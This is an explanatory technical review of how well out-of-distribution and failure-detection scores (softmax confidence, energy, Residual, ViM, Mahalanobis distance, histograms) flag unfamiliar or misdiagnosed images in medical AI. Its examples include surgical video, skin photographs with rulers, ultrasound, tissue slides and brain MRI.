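Distance is easy to explain as how far an image is from the ones the software learned from, but the number is much harder to use. A squared distance of 700 means little without the scores of familiar images for comparison. A percentile, such as "further out than 98% of familiar X-rays", would help, but it would not explain why the image is so far out.

The score is calculated from hundreds of unnamed features. Software can split it into contributions from separate directions in feature space, but each direction can mix all the features, so the largest contribution may be no easier to interpret than the total. The features don't record locations, so the score can't show where the pacemaker is. The software also can't display the class average as a typical X-ray, because the average is a list of numbers, not an image. A detector based on the nearest training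 images can at least show the clinician those images for comparison.

A radiologist can confirm a pacemaker by looking at the X-ray. In the unseen-sex test, though, they would see an ordinary X-ray of a woman's chest and might reasonably dismiss a correct flag as a false alarm. To understand the flag, they would need to know that the training set contained only men, which the score doesn't show.

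A multi-branch detector could also report the depth at which it flagged an image. The results of Anthony and Kamnitsas give little support for reading an early flag as a problem with texture or image quality and a late one as a problem with anatomy. Pacemakers were easiest to detect in the last part of both networks, while an unseen sex was easiest to detect in the third part of ResNet18 and the last part of VGG16. A late flag from VGG16 could therefore mean a metal device or a female patient, and a radiologist would have to check for both.

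## Energy scores: unfamiliar instruments in surgical video

The energy score combines all of a classifier's logits into one number. Liu, Owens and colleagues proposed it in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) as a replacement for softmax confidence that needs no retraining. It did well on everyday photographs but worse than guessing on surgical video, largely because some tools missing from the training set produced very large logits.

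### From logits to energy

For an image x with logits z₁ to z_K, one per label, the energy is

E(x) = −T · log Σ exp(zₖ/T)

The sum runs over all K labels, and T is a temperature, which Liu and colleagues set to 1. Familiar images should have low energy, so the detector flags an image when its energy is high.

For the X-ray with logits of 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials of the logits add up to 58.32. The natural logarithm of that sum is about 4.07, so the energy is −4.07. A second image with logits of 14, 11 and 10 has an energy of −14.07. Softmax confidence is 0.94 for both images, but the second looks much more familiar because its energy is lower.

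The two scores have a simple relationship at a temperature of 1:

log(softmax confidence) = E(x) + largest logit

Liu and colleagues argue that this sum loses information. A familiar image tends to have a lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so adding the two cancels part of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

An even simpler detector uses only the largest logit. With seven labels and a temperature of 1, the log-sum exceeds the largest logit by at most 1.95, so the two detectors usually rank images in much the same order.

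### Why familiar images might have low energy

Energy, like softmax confidence, is expected to separate familiar from unfamiliar images because training raises the correct label's logit only for familiar ones. Once that logit dominates the sum, raising it also lowers the energy, so Liu and colleagues expected unfamiliar images to have higher energy. They also describe energy as aligned with probability density, which is roughly how common similar images are in the training distribution.

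This argument has a gap because the training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding 10 to every logit of an image changes its energy by 10 without changing its loss. Ordinary training therefore doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits, which is what energy adds to softmax confidence. The level may still be informative, but only as a side effect of training.

On everyday photographs, energy separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than confidence did, on average. Liu and colleagues trained a network on small images of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. In one example, a familiar image had a confidence of 1.00 and an energy of −11.19, while an unfamiliar image of a house number had a confidence of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. Across six unfamiliar sets, using energy instead of confidence cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose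 from 90.9% to 91.9%, but on photographs of textures it fell from 88.5% to 85.2%.

### A benchmark built from gall-bladder operations

Gutbrod and colleagues designed OpenMIBOOD as a medical-image counterpart to OpenOOD, an existing benchmark for everyday photographs. It uses 14 datasets in three benchmarks, covering tissue slides, surgical video and brain MRI. Each benchmark has its own classifier and familiar images. The other images are grouped as covariate shift, near-OOD or far-OOD, and Gutbrod and colleagues want a detector to flag all three. All 24 detectors run on the same trained classifiers, so differences in the results come from the detectors.

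The surgical classifier is a ResNet18 that identifies the instrument in a video frame. Its seven labels are six tools, including a grasper and a clip applicator, and "no instrument". The familiar frames come from videos of six gall-bladder removals at one hospital and contain no visible smoke. Four videos supplied the training frames, one the tuning frames, and one the 427 test frames.

The table gives the AUROC for four detectors. The first two rows are covariate shift, the next three are near-OOD and the last two are far-OOD.

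| Unfamiliar frames | Softmax confidence | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium smoke, tool still clear | 23.8% | 23.7% | 39.1% | 63.6% |
| Heavy smoke, tool no longer clear | 40.3% | 40.3% | 75.1% | 81.1% |
| Gall-bladder surgery with other tools | 61.7% | 60.8% | 59.5% | 68.4% |
| Bowel surgery | 54.2% | 45.4% | 76.0% | 83.3% |
| Robotic kidney surgery on pigs | 34.6% | 14.4% | 95.5% | 91.7% |
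| Polyps in the bowel | 28.5% | 27.4% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| Cataract surgery | 36.6% | 41.3% | 66.3% | 60.6% |

Energy averaged 40.2% on the three near-OOD sets, ten points below softmax confidence. It also scored below 50% on both far-OOD sets, which should be easier to detect. The detector is of little use at that level, because it tends to rate unfamiliar images, such as those of an eye operation, as more typical of gall-bladder surgery than real gall-bladder images.

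The largest logit also averaged 40.2% on the near-OOD sets. The averages match because tuning selected a temperature of 0.1 for energy. At that temperature, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.00, which is the largest logit with its sign reversed.

### Why a robotic tool can look like a grasper

Energy scores perform worst on the robotic frames. The classifier's average confidence was 94.0% for the robotic frames it labelled "grasper", compared with 79.1% for the familiar frames it gave the same label. Gutbrod and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions and found most of the robotic frames near the graspers. They suggest that the classifier is biased towards "grasper" for tools that don't clearly fit any other label.

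A logit is a weighted sum of features, so it can keep growing as the features that count towards a label get stronger. Suppose the label "grasper" has a weight of 2 on one feature and 0 on another. A real grasper has values of 3 and 1, which give a logit of 6. A robotic tool has values of 5 and 9, which give a logit of 10. The robotic tool's larger logit doesn't mean that it is more like the graspers in the training set. It is very unlike them on the second feature, but that feature doesn't affect the logit because its weight is zero.

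The way the researchers divided the videos may also have lowered the scores, especially for smoke. All the clean test frames come from one operation that was not in the training set, while the smoky test frames come from five operations, four of which also supplied training frames. A slightly smoky view of a familiar patient could easily resemble the training images more than a clear view of a new patient. This can't explain the scores for the robotic frames, which show different operations on a different species. But every comparison still relies on clean frames from a single patient's operation, with only 40 grasper frames.

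### Residual: what the logits leave out

The surgical classifier turns 512 features into seven logits, so the features can change in at least 505 independent directions without affecting any logit. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced two scores to recover some of this lost information.

They call the simpler one Residual. It works as follows:

1. Compute the features of the training images, and shift their origin so that the logits have no constant term.
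2. Find the directions in which these features vary most, and keep a fixed number of them.
3. For a new image, remove the part of its features that lies in those main directions.
4. Measure the length of what remains.

Suppose the training images vary widely on two features and stay near zero on a third. An image with values of 6, 5 and 0.2 on these features has a residual of 0.2. One with values of 3, 2 and 4 has a residual of 4, even though its first two values are ordinary.

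Residual scored 95.5% on the robotic frames, while energy scored 14.4%. A third detector in the benchmark, which measures the unweighted distance from an image to nearby training images after rescaling the features to a common length, scored only 40.9%. This helps explain the gap, because the robotic frames seem to lie close to the training images overall but stand out in directions where those images barely vary. The Mahalanobis distance, which gives extra weight to such directions, scored 94.8%.

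Residual ignores the labels and misses anything unusual that lies along the main directions. It reached only 59.5% on gall-bladder surgery with other tools, slightly below energy. It also did poorly on some everyday photographs in Gutbrod and colleagues' ImageNet tests, where the near-OOD average was 48.4% for Residual and 76.4% for energy, the reverse of the surgical result.

They suggest that medical images vary less and usually have fewer labels, which may keep the features of familiar images closer together. The number of labels may also matter because an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 logits, through which much more of the information in its features can reach an energy score.

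### ViM: adding an extra label

Wang and colleagues' main proposal, ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines Residual with energy. It multiplies the residual r by a constant α and treats the result as the logit of an extra label, which stands for "unfamiliar". The score is the softmax probability of that label:

ViM(x) = exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ exp(zₖ))

The constant α is the average of the training images' largest logits divided by their average residual, which puts the extra logit on a similar scale to the real ones. Ranking images by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by αr + E(x), where E(x) is the energy at a temperature of 1.

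Suppose the average largest logit is 4 and the average residual is 2, so α is 2. An image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 and a residual of 4 has an extra logit of 8 and a ViM score of 98%. If its logits were 14, 11 and 10 instead, the same residual would give a score of only 0.2%, so an image with a large residual can still score low if its logits are large.

This explanation is plausible for the robotic frames, where ViM scored 91.7%, about four points below Residual. Gutbrod and colleagues also apply it to medium smoke, writing that Residual does well on those frames and that the weak energy signal, at 23.7%, lowers ViM's score. But their results show 39.1% for Residual and 63.6% for ViM. The averages and the other metrics agree with those figures, so the written claim is probably a mistake.

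The smoke figures are also odd because ViM beats both of the scores it is supposed to combine. If ViM ranks a smoky frame above a clean one, at least one of its two parts must be higher for the smoky frame. Its AUROC therefore can't exceed the sum of the two separate AUROCs, which is just under 63%. The reported figure is slightly higher, so ViM must use a different residual from the one in the Residual column.

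Tuning selected a subspace setting of 256 for ViM and 128 for Residual, so the two methods differ in more than energy. The same mismatch affects the robotic frames, where energy may not explain the whole drop. A clean test would keep the residual fixed and add or remove only the energy.

Even so, ViM had the best near-OOD average of the four detectors in the table, at 81.1%, compared with 77.0% for Residual. Energy may carry some useful information when combined with a better signal. Krumpl and colleagues left energy out of their multi-layer detector, so a large logit cannot directly lower that detector's score.

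### What a surgeon could inspect

Energy has no unit and no natural zero. Logits of −6, −9 and −10 give an energy of about 5.93, with the same 0.94 confidence as before, and the change of sign has no special meaning. A retrained classifier could give every frame the same probabilities as the old one but energies lower by 10. Its developers would then have to set a new threshold, and a surgeon who had learned what a normal score looked like would have to relearn it.

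ViM does produce a percentage, but it is easy to misread as the probability that an image is unfamiliar. In the example above, an ordinary image with logits of 4, 1 and 0 and an average residual of 2 scores 48%, because the constant α is designed to put typical familiar images near the middle of the scale.

None of these scores shows which part of the frame is unusual or points to similar training images. A surgeon can see smoke or a robotic arm but may not be able to tell whether it affects the classifier. Gutbrod and colleagues' saliency map for one frame with medium smoke showed the classifier relying mainly on the area around the instrument. Smoke elsewhere may hardly change the features, so a detector that does not flag it may do no harm. Heavy smoke over the tool is more serious, and energy still scored only 40.3% there.

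Showing all seven logits would help the surgeon a little, since each is labeled with the name of a tool or "no instrument". A surgeon who sees a very high value for "grasper" beside a picture of a robotic arm can reject it at once. But most of that help comes from the label, which the software would show anyway. The size of the logit is useful only when shown with the usual range for that label.

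OpenMax, another detector in the benchmark, makes this kind of comparison. It measures how far an image's logits are from the average logits of each class, then moves part of their total to an extra "unknown" label, so an unusually high grasper logit can count as a warning sign. OpenMax averaged 66.0% on the near-OOD sets and scored 64.5% on the robotic frames, far better than energy. A display could show a similar comparison, for example "grasper: 14, usual range 5 to 9", though Gutbrod and colleagues did not test any display with surgeons. Such a display would be little help with medium smoke, where OpenMax scored 24.0%.

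## Rulers in skin photographs: an unfamiliar image is not the same as a wrong diagnosis

Smoke at the edge of a surgical video frame makes the image unfamiliar, but the classifier may still identify the instrument correctly. In their 2024 paper, Anthony and Kamnitsas scored 16 detectors on two tasks, finding unfamiliar images and finding wrong diagnoses. The detectors that did best on the first task were usually not the best on the second.

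### The same photograph with and without a ruler

Anthony and Kamnitsas sorted two public collections by hand. The first holds photographs of skin lesions, which the classifier had to label as a nevus (an ordinary mole) or something else. They trained it on nine tenths of the 1,403 photographs without a ruler and kept the rest as familiar test images. Another 250 photographs with a grid ruler served as the unfamiliar images. The second collection holds breast ultrasounds labelled normal, benign or malignant. Of these, 552 have no annotations and 228 have added markings.

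Comparing accuracy on images with and without a ruler or annotation would not show the effect of the ruler or annotation, because the two groups can differ in other ways. About 23% of the ultrasounds without annotations are normal, compared with 3% of those with them, presumably because people mark images that contain something worth measuring. If the classifier did worse on annotated images, the reason might be that those cases are harder.

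Anthony and Kamnitsas therefore removed the artefact from each of the 478 images by outlining it pixel by pixel, filling the outline with pixels from elsewhere in the same image and smoothing the edges. The patient, the lesion and the camera stay the same, so if the classifier's diagnosis changes, the cause must be either the artefact or the repair. They avoided using a generative model because it might have introduced a new unfamiliar pattern or changed the true diagnosis.

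The repair is still a guess at what the ruler covered. Patching an equally large area of ruler-free skin would show how many diagnoses change because of the editing alone. Borderline diagnoses could change easily.

### How a ruler can make a classifier surer

Classifiers can be very confident about unfamiliar images, as with the robotic instruments. The paired images show that an artefact can cause this confidence. In one example the classifier is confident and right only when the ruler is present, and in another it is confident and wrong only when the ruler is present.

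Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest that a ruler may happen to resemble a pattern of light and dark that goes with a diagnosis in the training images, just as a white patch might on an X-ray.

A theoretical result about networks built from ReLUs, units that replace negative values with zero, offers another possible explanation for high confidence on a photograph with a ruler. As an image moves further from the training data in one direction, each logit eventually changes at a steady rate, and the gap between the highest logit and the others usually keeps growing. If there are two labels and the gap grows by 0.5 for each unit of distance, the confidence is 73% at 2 units and 99.3% at 10. But this result concerns images arbitrarily far from the training data, and real pixels have a limited range, so a chance resemblance seems more likely to explain the high confidence.

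### One score, two tasks

Failure detection means telling wrong diagnoses from right ones, whether or not the image is unfamiliar. Its AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen right one. The detector and its scores are the same as in out-of-distribution detection, but each image is labeled by whether its diagnosis was wrong instead of whether the image was unfamiliar.

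A detector can be perfect at finding unfamiliar images and poor at finding wrong diagnoses. Suppose two photographs with rulers have distances of 9 and 8, and two without have distances of 3 and 2. The classifier is wrong only on the photograph with a distance of 3. Both ruler photographs have larger distances than the other two, so the AUROC for unfamiliar images is 100%. The misdiagnosed photograph has a larger distance than only one of the three correctly diagnosed ones, so the AUROC for errors is 33%.

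The table gives both measures for ResNet18, averaged over five training runs. DICE is a confidence-based method that ignores the less important weights in the last layer. Anthony and Kamnitsas tuned it on unfamiliar images, so its figures are upper bounds.

| Score | Rulers: unfamiliar images | Rulers: errors | Annotations: unfamiliar images | Annotations: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 49.3% | 64.0% | 55.8% | 66.3% |
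| Energy | 48.5% | 63.6% | 57.6% | 69.8% |
| DICE (tuned) | 68.5% | 67.8% | 58.0% | 70.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.9% | 62.1% | 77.1% | 52.7% |
| Multi-branch Mahalanobis | 80.7% | 61.7% | 77.4% | 53.9% |

Softmax confidence is no better than guessing at detecting rulers, while the Mahalanobis distance is fairly good. These results are for particular artefacts, and Anthony and colleagues later found that an artefact's colour also matters. Softmax confidence is better than the distance at detecting wrong diagnoses. On ultrasound it leads by almost 14 points, and the distance is close to guessing. On skin it leads by only two points, which is weak evidence of a difference with about 140 familiar test images.

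Softmax confidence is not good at finding errors either. When a correct diagnosis is paired with a wrong one, the correct one has the higher confidence only 64.0% of the time.

Anthony and Kamnitsas report that distance was weak at finding errors at every layer, though they give figures only for an early one. The features at that layer record edges and textures rather than disease, but this may not fully explain the poor result, since later layers did badly too. Results on other data are similar. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt and Glocker, 2022) compared nine confidence scores on six medical datasets, using only familiar images. None of the advanced methods consistently beat softmax confidence at finding errors, including methods that improve OOD detection.

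### Distance first, then confidence

Anthony and Kamnitsas then tried using both signals in sequence:

1. Compute the Mahalanobis distance, and reject the image if it is too far from the training images.
2. For the images that remain, compute the softmax confidence, and reject the diagnosis if it is too low.
3. Report only the diagnoses that pass both stages.

The tests used VGG16 classifiers. Filtering by confidence alone left more accurate diagnoses but hardly reduced the share of images with artefacts. Filtering by distance alone removed more of those images, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than with no filtering, even on familiar images. When both stages were used, the remaining diagnoses were more accurate and fewer of them depended on an artefact.

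The drawback of using two stages is that they reject more cases. Anthony and Kamnitsas set each threshold from the familiar images' scores, apparently so that 75% of them pass. Out of 1,000 familiar images, one stage would then reject 250, and two would reject about 440 if their rejections were independent. Few clinics would accept that many rejections. If each stage passed 95% instead, the two together would reject between 50 and 100, but they would also let more artefacts and errors through.

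The comparison also slightly favours using the two stages together, because a stricter filter can raise accuracy just by keeping fewer, easier cases. A fairer comparison would tighten the confidence threshold until confidence alone rejected as many images as the two stages do together.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), a later study of everyday photographs, gives some idea of when the extra stage is worth having. The researchers also use one threshold for unfamiliarity and another for confidence, and search for the pair that works best. On their measure, the pair can't do worse than a single score, because one threshold can always be set to let every image through. The gain over a single score was substantial for far-OOD images and marginal for near-OOD ones. Rulers and annotations are closer to near-OOD images, so a hospital shouldn't expect the larger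 gain.

Another option is to merge the two signals into one number, but this can make errors harder to detect. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) combined softmax confidence with entropy, which measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. Adding a simple feature distance lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from about 92% to 88%. This was a single training run on familiar everyday photographs, so it is weak evidence about hospitals.

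Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, had more success by combining softmax confidence with only part of the feature distance. They argue that a feature distance mostly measures how well an image fits its class, which softmax confidence already reflects. So they keep only the part of the features that the Residual score uses, and measure its distance from the same part of the features of training images in the predicted class. The combination matched or beat confidence alone in 379 of 385 tests on altered or unusual photographs, though the gains were sometimes tiny. The method has not yet been tested on images containing rulers or pacemakers.

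### Right only because of the ruler

In the artefact-removal experiment, some correct diagnoses became wrong when the artefact was removed. Failure detection still counts the original diagnoses as successes, so a detector's score improves when it accepts them. Anthony and Kamnitsas found that, among images with artefacts, such diagnoses made up a larger share after filtering by confidence than before.

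Suppose a classifier is right on 70 of 100 ruler photographs, but 10 of those 70 are right only because the ruler pushes the answer towards "not nevus". This effect helps while doctors mostly put rulers beside suspicious lesions. If a clinic starts measuring every mole, the same effect causes false alarms, and the classifier's confidence may be just as high as before. Accuracy measured before the change would not reflect this problem.

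### Should a detector look for unfamiliar images or for errors?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a detector should reject every input outside a model's scope, which they define as the set of inputs the model labels correctly. By this standard, a detector that targets unfamiliar images is wrong when it rejects an unfamiliar image the model would have labelled correctly, and when it accepts a familiar image the model gets wrong.

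They also object that "unfamiliar" has no fixed boundary. In one example, a network correctly labels 93.7% of small everyday photographs, but its accuracy falls to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the photographs get brighter in three steps. Treating the first step as out-of-distribution would mean rejecting images even though the network labels four fifths of them correctly. Errors can be identified without such a boundary if the correct labels are known.

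This position has gained support in fields close to medical classification. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft by camera, treats monitoring for errors as a refinement of OOD detection. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) tests networks that outline organs and tumours, and finds that they still outline some scans from shifted data well but fail on some familiar ones.

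Anthony and Kamnitsas accept much of this but think counting errors may be too simple, because it ignores diagnoses that are right for the wrong reason. Li, Sha and colleagues go further and count every accepted OOD image as a failure, whatever label it received.

Li, Lu and colleagues raise a different difficulty. Developers usually design and train a classifier to give the same answer when only the appearance of an image changes. The better they succeed, the less the classifier's output can reveal the change. Li, Lu and colleagues also found that training a network to be unsure about a collection of unrelated images reduced its accuracy on photographs with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

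For an unseen disease, it hardly matters whether a detector should flag unfamiliar images or wrong diagnoses, because every available label is wrong. For rulers, scanners and other changes in appearance, the right target depends on what the hospital will do with the flag. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025) show this with fetal ultrasound in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*. Their main classifier identifies the part of the body in view. They trained three more classifiers on the same images to identify the scanner, the image type and the mother's weight group, and computed uncertainty scores from all four.

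The scanner classifier's uncertainty was the best at detecting images from another hospital or from cheaper machines. But the main classifier's own uncertainty was better for choosing which of its answers to withhold. The researchers recommend judging a detector by how well it finds unfamiliar images if it is used to show when a model needs retraining, and by how well it finds errors if it is used to send doubtful cases to a doctor.

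That division seems right, but a hospital can measure error detection only on the kinds of image for which it already has correct diagnoses. A score chosen because it finds errors in those images may fail on an image with an artefact that none of them contain. This is a good reason to keep a distance score running even where it adds little to error detection.

### Two warnings that need different checks

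Clinicians who see only a message such as "unreliable result" can't tell whether the image is unlike the training images or the classifier has low confidence in the diagnosis, and these problems call for different responses.

After a warning that the image is unfamiliar, a clinician should check the photograph for a ruler, ink or other markings, or signs that it was taken in an unusual way, before examining the lesion. If there is a ruler, a dermatologist could take another photograph without it and run the classifier again. This repeats the artefact-removal experiment with a real image instead of a repaired one. If the diagnosis changed, that would be a strong reason to ignore the software. If it stayed the same, that would suggest the ruler made no difference, though the diagnosis could still be wrong. For an ultrasound, the clinician could run the classifier on a saved copy without the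 annotations.

After the second warning, retaking the photograph may not help, because the image could be ordinary and the lesion ambiguous. The clinician needs to examine the lesion, consider the other labels and perhaps ask a colleague or order a biopsy.

Saliency maps did not expose the false pneumothorax alarms described earlier, and they cannot replace this second check either. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them at others. At two hospitals in Hanoi, 56.6% of the findings reported by one network were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence cut this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half whose maps were most concentrated on the chest. At the original hospital, selecting by map slightly increased the share of false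 findings.

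## New scanners and hospitals: tissue slides and brain MRI

When a hospital replaces a scanner, every new image may differ slightly from the training images. Retaking the image doesn't solve this, as it can when a ruler appears in a skin photograph. OpenMIBOOD's two other benchmarks, on tissue slides and brain MRI, show which signals respond to this kind of change. Evidence from other studies is needed to tell whether the diagnoses also get worse.

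### The slides and the scans

The tissue benchmark uses 503 slides of seven human and canine tumour types, stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the usual purple and pink dyes. The classifier labels each 50-pixel-wide crop as a dividing cell, a lookalike, or other tissue. Gutbrod and colleagues trained it on 40 slides of one tumour type from one scanner. Two further sets show the same tumour type on other scanners, a mild covariate shift. The near-OOD slides show the other six tumour types, most of which also differ in scanner or staining procedure.

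The MRI benchmark's Alzheimer's classifier was trained on T1-weighted scans, in which fluid looks dark, from seven scanners. Gutbrod and colleagues withheld every scan from an eighth, the Siemens Vision, to serve as the new scanner. They also tested the same people's T2-weighted scans, in which fluid looks bright. The near-OOD sets are the strokes, tumours and CT scans described earlier.

### When only the equipment changes

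The table gives the AUROC for four detectors. Lee and colleagues' weighted Mahalanobis sum adds up distances from many layers. ViM combines energy with the part of the features that the logits leave out.

| Change | Weighted Mahalanobis sum | ViM | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue: other scanners | 99.2% | 59.7% | 53.4% | 54.5% |
| MRI: new scanner | 100% | 97.6% | 54.5% | 47.9% |
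| MRI: T2-weighted instead of T1-weighted | 100% | 100% | 19.4% | 19.8% |
| MRI: average of the two changes | 100% | 98.8% | 37.0% | 33.9% |

The main results of Gutbrod and colleagues include only the average of the two MRI changes, which is misleading for softmax confidence. The average of 37.0% is low because of the T2-weighted scans, while softmax confidence is close to guessing for the new scanner. In about four out of five pairs, the classifier was more confident about a T2-weighted scan than about a scan of the type it was trained on. The reversed brightness of fluid may push the classifier firmly towards one label, but nobody has tested this.

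ViM does much better on the new MRI scanner. To catch 95% of the Siemens Vision scans, it would also have to flag 11% of familiar scans, compared with 87% for softmax confidence. But the Siemens Vision stored its images in a different orientation from the other seven scanners, so Gutbrod and colleagues had to realign them. A scanner more like the others could be harder to detect.

On tissue slides, ViM barely responds to a new scanner. Gutbrod and colleagues randomly altered the training crops to help the classifier cope with unseen data, which may have made its last layer insensitive to the differences a new scanner produces. This can't be the whole explanation, because they also added noise and blur to the MRI training scans, and ViM still detected the new MRI scanner.

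### Why the top method comes with a warning

The weighted sum ranks first of the 24 detectors, but Gutbrod and colleagues mark its results as potentially misleading. For two of the new tumour types, the slides came from the same institution and scanner as the training slides and had the same stain, so the tumour is the only obvious change. The AUROC is 71.5% and 73.8% on these two sets, but averages 99.5% on the five sets where the equipment or staining also changed.

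The detector is less useful than an AUROC of 71.5% might suggest, because to catch 95% of the crops from that tumour type, it would also have to flag 84% of the familiar crops. For the other type, it would have to flag 87%. The paper calls these figures FPR95 and defines it in the usual way, as the share of unfamiliar images missed when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. But the figures are exact fractions of 251, the number of familiar test crops, so they must be the share of familiar crops wrongly flagged.

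The weighted sum is the only top method that uses early layers, which respond to edges, shapes and colours. A new scanner or stain changes these features, while a new tumour type may leave them much the same. Detecting a new scanner is useful, but a pathologist should not take the absence of a flag as evidence that the tumour is a familiar type.

The method also fits its weights on OOD images, which a hospital would not have before installing a new scanner. Here those images probably included the two difficult tumour types, and the method still did badly on them.

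The next table gives the near-OOD averages for all three medical benchmarks, with those for everyday photographs alongside.

| Detector | Tissue slides | Surgical video | Brain MRI | Medical average | Everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Mahalanobis sum | 91.8% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 96.1% | 54.5% |
| ViM | 62.7% | 81.1% | 98.4% | 80.7% | 72.1% |
| Softmax confidence | 55.9% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 53.2% | 76.0% |
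| Energy | 56.9% | 40.2% | 49.4% | 48.8% | 76.4% |

The detectors' ranking on everyday photographs is almost the reverse of their ranking on medical images. SCALE, a variant of the energy score, was the best detector on photographs, where it averaged 81.4%, but it averaged only 59.7% on the medical sets. A hospital that chose its detector from a ranking based on photographs would probably choose a poor one.

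ViM averages 80.7% across the three medical benchmarks, but that figure is a poor guide to any one of them because ViM is nearly perfect on MRI and weak on tissue. On tissue, the six feature-based detectors average 66.1%, against 55.8% for the nine that use probabilities or logits. About half of that gap is due to one method, the weighted sum, since the other five feature-based detectors average 60.9%.

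High scores on unseen brain lesions may also be partly due to differences in equipment and image preparation. The stroke and tumour scans come from other collections, and the publishers of the tumour scans had already resampled them and removed the skull. Unlike the two difficult tissue sets, which show new tumours on the original scanners, the MRI benchmark has no set that changes only the lesion. Its results therefore can't separate the effect of a lesion from the effects of where the scan came from and how it was prepared.

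### How far brightness alone can go

If a detector mainly responds to equipment, a neural network may be unnecessary. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, tested a detector that uses only the brightness of an image. It works as follows:

1. Resample the scan to a standard resolution, and rescale its brightness to run from 0 to 1.
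2. Divide that range into bins, and record the share of the scan's points that falls in each bin.
3. Compress this list of shares slightly, keeping almost all of its variation.
4. Measure the distance to the nearest list from the training scans, and flag the scan if it is large.

With three bins, a training scan might have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for dark, medium and bright. Its distance from a new scan with shares of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 is √(0.2² + 0² + 0.2²), or about 0.28. This distance is easy to interpret, unlike one across 512 features, because it comes from the new scan having fewer dark points and more bright ones.

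Vasiliuk and colleagues compared this histogram method with six others, most of them based on neural networks, in 13 tests on chest CT and brain MRI. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar scans, it missed 25% of unfamiliar ones on average, while the best of the other six missed 31%. Its advantage came from MRI, where it missed none of the unfamiliar scans in five of seven tests. On CT it matched the best network-based method that uses features, but another network did better than both.

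One of those perfect MRI results is suspicious. The unfamiliar scans showed glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, and Vasiliuk and colleagues had limited them to the same MRI setting and scanner model as the training scans. A tumour usually fills only a small part of the head, so it seems unlikely to change overall brightness enough to separate the two collections perfectly, and they probably differ in some other way. Vasiliuk and colleagues recommend running a simple method like this one first, to find tests that a detector can pass by responding to a trivial difference.

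A histogram doesn't record where each bright or dark point lies. Shuffling all the points in a scan would destroy the anatomy but leave the histogram unchanged. Histograms are therefore a sensible baseline for detecting changes in equipment but a poor choice for finding a small new lesion.

### Does a flag for a new scanner predict a worse result?

Readers can't determine this from OpenMIBOOD, because Gutbrod and colleagues report each classifier's performance only on familiar test images. Vasiliuk and colleagues also measured performance on the unfamiliar scans, but their networks outline abnormalities rather than diagnose them. The researchers graded these outlines with the Dice score, which ranges from 0 (no overlap with an expert's outline) to 1 (a perfect match).

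The histogram method flagged every MRI scan from another source with different scanners, although the outlines there were only slightly worse, with the average Dice score falling from 0.92 to 0.89. It missed 88% of the CT scans from other scanners, even though the Dice score fell from 0.50 to 0.18. This may be partly because CT brightness follows a calibrated scale, whereas MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so a new MRI scanner can change the histogram without making the anatomy any harder to outline. The drop in the CT score may also partly reflect differences in how experts marked the two collections.

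Even a perfect detector of new scanners would help little in judging whether an individual patient's result is correct. Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% on scans from the old scanner and 85% on scans from the new one. The detector would flag every scan from the new scanner, although the classifier is right on 85% of them. These flags justify checking the classifier at that site but are only weak evidence that any one result is wrong.

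More recent studies have found serious losses of accuracy, but they do not establish the missing connection. Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage*, trained a classifier for four skin diagnoses on images and medical details from two established collections. When they tested it on 1,376 smartphone photographs from Brazil, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 66.0%, and the share of melanomas it recognised fell from 66.7% to 41.2%.

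Softmax confidence also became worse at detecting errors, with its AUROC for that task falling from 81.8% to 69.5%. A hospital that relied on low confidence to catch wrong diagnoses would have caught them less reliably, while errors also became more common.

The loss of accuracy on smartphone photographs came partly from a different mix of diagnoses. Basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, made up 5% of the training collections and 61% of the smartphone photographs. To remove this difference, Shakir and colleagues repeatedly drew samples with equal numbers of each diagnosis. The gap in macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each diagnosis equal weight, shrank from 19.4 points to 14.8. The remaining gap, which is most of the loss, could come from the phones, the patients or other differences between the collections.

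Shakir and colleagues also measured OOD detection, but on different images, which showed diagnoses outside the classifier's four labels. Softmax confidence reached 50.2% and energy 59.9%. These results are for new diseases, so they don't show whether either score would flag the smartphone photographs, let alone the misdiagnosed ones.

More encouragingly, Shakir and colleagues built a filter in the same study from confidence and three related signals, setting its threshold without using any smartphone photographs. The filter accepted 32.4% of familiar cases but only 11.5% of smartphone cases, and the accepted diagnoses were right 97.9% and 93.0% of the time, respectively. The classifier's output was therefore less certain on the smartphone images overall, but the filter saves little work on them because it sends almost nine in ten cases back to a doctor.

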